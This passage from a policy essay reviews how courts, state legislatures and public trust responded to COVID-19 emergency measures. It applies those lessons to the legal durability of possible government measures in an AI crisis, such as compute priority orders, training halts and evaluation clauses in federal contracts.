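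Timing had only a marginal effect. In June 2021, Justice Kavanaugh voted to let the eviction ban run for a few more weeks, but in August he voted to end it. The OSHA and health-worker rules had the same timing, yet the Supreme Court blocked the OSHA rule and allowed the other. Title 42 was older than both and lasted more than a year longer than the OSHA rule.

The appointing president's party has a visible effect on which judges issue nationwide injunctions. ABA Journal's *Which judges are most likely to issue nationwide injunctions?* describes a study that found Democratic appointees issued 59 of the 64 nationwide injunctions against Trump administration policies, while Republican appointees issued all 14 against Biden's policies through 2023. However, these figures partly reflect where challengers chose to sue.

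The effect is smaller across ordinary cases. Mok and Posner, in *Constitutional Challenges to Public Health Orders in Federal Courts*, found that governments lost only 14.2 percent of the time. In the cases governments lost, Republican appointees were more receptive to claims about guns and property, and Democratic appointees to claims about abortion. Judges also split along ideological lines over federal eviction bans and vaccine mandates, but not completely. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Workplace Vaccine Rules Hit Republican Judge Blockade* counted seven rulings in favor of Biden's vaccine rules, three of them by Republican appointees.

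Roberts and Kavanaugh voted with the Supreme Court's three Democratic appointees to keep the health-worker rule. Gorsuch also sided with the Democratic appointees when he voted against prolonging Title 42.

### Too few cases

Appellate courts ruled on whether a statute authorized each of six measures: debt cancellation, the eviction ban, Title 42, the OSHA rule, the health-worker rule and the contractor mandate. Predicting that measures based on precise statutory text survive and those based on vague text fail gives the right result for four of the six. Predicting that payments survive and commands fail is right for three. The crudest prediction, that the side Republican officials favored wins, is right for all except the health-worker rule.

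Getting five of the six cases right is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who tossed a coin for each case would have about an 11 percent chance of getting at least five right. If six people did this independently, there would be about a 50 percent chance that at least one of them scored that well. Someone who tries six explanations on six cases can therefore easily find one that fits well by luck.

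The best explanation is probably how far each measure strayed from its statute's usual use. Protecting Medicare patients from infected nurses is close to what the health secretary already does. Canceling $430 billion of debt is far from adjusting loan terms for soldiers, and banning evictions is far from fumigation. This explanation fits all six measures, but only because it was drawn from them, and "close" is vague.

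Later rulings offer a slightly fairer test. Courts struck down the tariffs even though a Republican president had imposed them, which counts against the political rule. In the Anthropic dispute, the government kept its power to remove a supplier from military systems but lost its ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company. Closeness fits both results, although further appeals could change the Anthropic rulings.

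The table also makes cooperative measures look legally safer than anyone has shown them to be, because courts rarely review them. Arnold (2022), in *Rules for Operating at Warp Speed*, notes that the program spent $18 billion in less than a year without the normal contract reporting and congressional oversight. Some of that spending might not have survived a legal challenge, but nobody had a reason to bring one. Officials can accept that uncertainty when everyone involved wants the deal, but it would be unwise to rely on the same legal theory against a company that objects.

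### Winning in court and working

The PREP Act's core immunity survived nearly every challenge, but the Act served injured people badly. Its compensation program had paid only 60 COVID-19 claims by June 2026. Courts were not going to fix this, because Congress had written the program that way and barred judicial review.

By contrast, most federal employees had already complied with their vaccine requirement when a judge blocked it, so the ruling came too late to prevent their vaccinations.

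The health-worker rule is harder to judge. McGarry and colleagues found that mandates did not worsen reported staff shortages in the nursing homes they studied. But *Promoting Public Health with Blunt Instruments*, which used a monthly survey of households, found that a state mandate reduced the probability of working in health care by 6 percent. Workers in jobs specific to health care, such as nursing, left at higher rates, and employers were slower to replace them. The two studies measured different things, so both could be right. The Supreme Court's approval of the rule does not settle whether it was worth the loss of staff.

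### The states cut back

Many legislatures took powers away after officials had used them. KFF Health News' *Over Half of States Have Rolled Back Public Health Powers in Pandemic* (2021) counted at least 26 states that had permanently limited public health powers. The Center for Public Health Law Research's *Nearly half of all states have now passed laws limiting authority* (2022) counted only new limits on executive emergency orders and found them in 21 states by May 2022. In 14 of those states, the limits applied to the governor, state officials and local officials.

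Few state legislatures expanded emergency authority. State legislators introduced 1,531 bills on public health authority between January 2021 and May 2022 and passed 191, according to the Center for Public Health Law Research's *Trends in US State Public Health Emergency Laws, 2021–2022* (2023). Only 17 of the 191 expanded emergency authority.

Stanford Health Policy's *States Adopt Dangerous Legal Reforms Undercutting Public Health Emergency Powers* (2024) describes 65 laws in 24 states that restrict public health powers beyond the COVID-19 pandemic. Four states banned requirements for vaccination or proof of vaccination, five banned mask mandates, seven limited officials' power to close businesses, and eleven limited restrictions on religious gatherings. In three states, officials will not enforce a federal order they consider unconstitutional, regardless of how courts rule. NPR's *Weakened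 public health powers raise outbreak risks* (2026) reported that, by June 2026, at least 15 laws in 11 states restricted the declaration of a public health emergency.

Some of these laws seem reasonable. In Florida, for example, a local health order runs out after seven days, and the officials who issue it have to justify its breadth. Mello and her coauthors oppose laws that ban mask or vaccine requirements, but they think requiring officials to explain their orders could help. James Hodge, a public health law professor at Arizona State University, told NPR he was "fine with" more accountability for the most restrictive measures. The Commonwealth Fund's *Modernizing Public Health Emergency Powers Laws Again* calls the state laws dangerous overreach but concedes that many Americans no longer accept the balance between liberty and public health that states struck after September 11.

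Kansas and other states acted earlier in 2021, before Biden announced his vaccine mandates, so the mandates cannot have caused all of this. Those states were reacting mostly to closures and mask orders from governors and local officials. The lesson for AI is that a governor or secretary can win every lawsuit over an emergency order and still have less power in the next emergency.

### Did mandates cost trust?

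Trust in the CDC has fallen a long way. In early 2020, 85 percent of Americans and 90 percent of Republicans trusted the agency, according to CIDRAP's *Trust in CDC near pandemic-era low after vaccine schedule changes*, an article on a KFF poll. By January 2026, less than half the public trusted it on vaccines.

The timing makes it hard to blame mandates for the whole decline. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Poll* (2026), which asked a somewhat different question, found that trust held steady at around 75 percent from 2022 to 2025, then dropped to 50 percent within a year. It fell from 92 to 34 percent among Democrats and rose slightly among Republicans. Polling by KFF (2026) shows the same two stages, first a large loss of Republican trust during the pandemic and then a loss of Democratic trust after Kennedy became health secretary. Mandates may have contributed to the first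 stage, but closures, changing advice and partisan arguments happened in the same years.

Americans did not turn against vaccine requirements in general, either. In the Harvard poll, 77 percent supported them for schoolchildren, about the same share as in 2021.

*Do COVID-19 Vaccination Policies Backfire?*, a review, concludes that mandates increased total vaccination but may backfire where few people support them. One comparison of American states seemed to show this effect, because states with COVID-19 vaccine mandates later had lower uptake of boosters and flu shots than states that had banned such mandates.

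Fitzgerald explains in *US states that mandated COVID-19 vaccination see higher, not lower, takeup* that this result depended on comparing states with equal COVID-19 vaccination rates. If mandates raised vaccination, a state with a mandate probably started with more reluctant residents than a state that reached the same rate without one. Those residents would have been more likely to skip the booster anyway. When Fitzgerald stopped adjusting for vaccination rates, the mandate states had higher uptake of both boosters and flu shots. He warns that neither analysis shows what the mandates caused.

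Gavi's *We can’t entirely blame COVID vaccine mandates for lower vaccination rates today* adds that countries that largely avoided mandates have similar problems. Gavi finances vaccination programs, so it has an interest in the subject, but the comparison is fair. Mandates probably reduced trust among people who already disliked them, though nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### Four measures for an AI crisis

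The entries below are judgments based on the pandemic cases and the 2026 disputes. The time estimates in particular could easily be wrong.

| Measure | Likely legal basis | Likely challenger | Weakest point | Plausible time in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order for computing capacity to repair infrastructure | Defense Production Act, section 101(a) | A displaced cloud customer | The Act may lapse | Weeks or months, until the supplier fills the order |
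| 60-day halt to large training runs | A general law such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Any affected developer | The statute does not mention halting training | A few days to a month, with perhaps a one-in-three chance of lasting all 60 days |
| Outside evaluation as a term of federal contracts | Agencies' purchasing powers | A developer or trade association | Reaching models the government does not buy | Years, until a president revokes it |
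| Temporary halt under a new, short statute | The statute itself | The developer ordered to stop | Evidence of the danger | The full term, perhaps 45 days |

After an AI-caused blackout, a federal agency might need thousands of chips to check and rewrite utilities' software. A priority-rated order would put that work ahead of a cloud company's other customers. A lawsuit would probably fail, because the Act clearly covers restoring critical infrastructure. The more immediate legal danger is that the Act lapses first. The order would give the government computing power, but not necessarily engineers who understand the utilities' systems. Officials would also have to make sure it did not displace hospitals.

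A halt to AI training ordered under a general statute would resemble the August eviction ban, which lasted 23 of its planned 61 days. If the president declared an emergency over foreign theft of AI models and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to stop all training above some size, developers would argue that a power to regulate foreign transactions does not cover domestic research. After the tariff ruling, they would probably win.

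Challengers might not win quickly. The tariffs stayed in force for almost nine months after the first court ruled against them, and judges may hesitate to lift a halt if the government presents secret evidence of danger. A single stay during an appeal could keep the order in force for its whole term.

Under the 2025 limits on universal injunctions, a judge might block a training restriction only for the companies that sued. Limiting the injunction this way would help the government less than it did with the contractor mandate, because there are so few frontier AI developers. Once one of them was free to train, the others would have a strong reason to sue immediately.

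Under an evaluation clause, an agency could refuse to buy a model until an independent evaluator had tested it for dangerous abilities. The clause concerns the product the government is paying for, so it is much closer to the health-worker rule than to the contractor mandate. The companies that signed the White House accord have already agreed to hire outside auditors, so they have less reason to sue. The clause would be more vulnerable to legal challenge if it required tests of every model a contractor trained, including models it never offered to the government.

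Leverage is a bigger problem than legality, since a developer can refuse the terms, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon's.

Congress could pass a statute letting a secretary halt a particular model or training run for 45 days after a written finding of imminent danger, with a hearing soon afterward. That would remove most of the dispute over the government's authority, so the developer would challenge the evidence instead and might also claim that officials were punishing its speech. Mello advises health officials to state the evidence when they issue an order and explain why a less burdensome measure would not work, and the same advice applies here. A first order would probably last its full term, but a third or fourth renewal on the same evidence would be much harder to defend.

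Passing such a law does not guarantee that anyone will use it. Mello and her coauthors note that no constitutional provision or emergency statute required officials to act against COVID-19, and Goitein describes Trump as "restrained to a fault" in using his powers to get medical supplies. An official who wants American companies to stay ahead of China might also hesitate. The law could reduce that risk by requiring the secretary to explain to Congress, within a few days, any decision not to act on an outside evaluator's warning.
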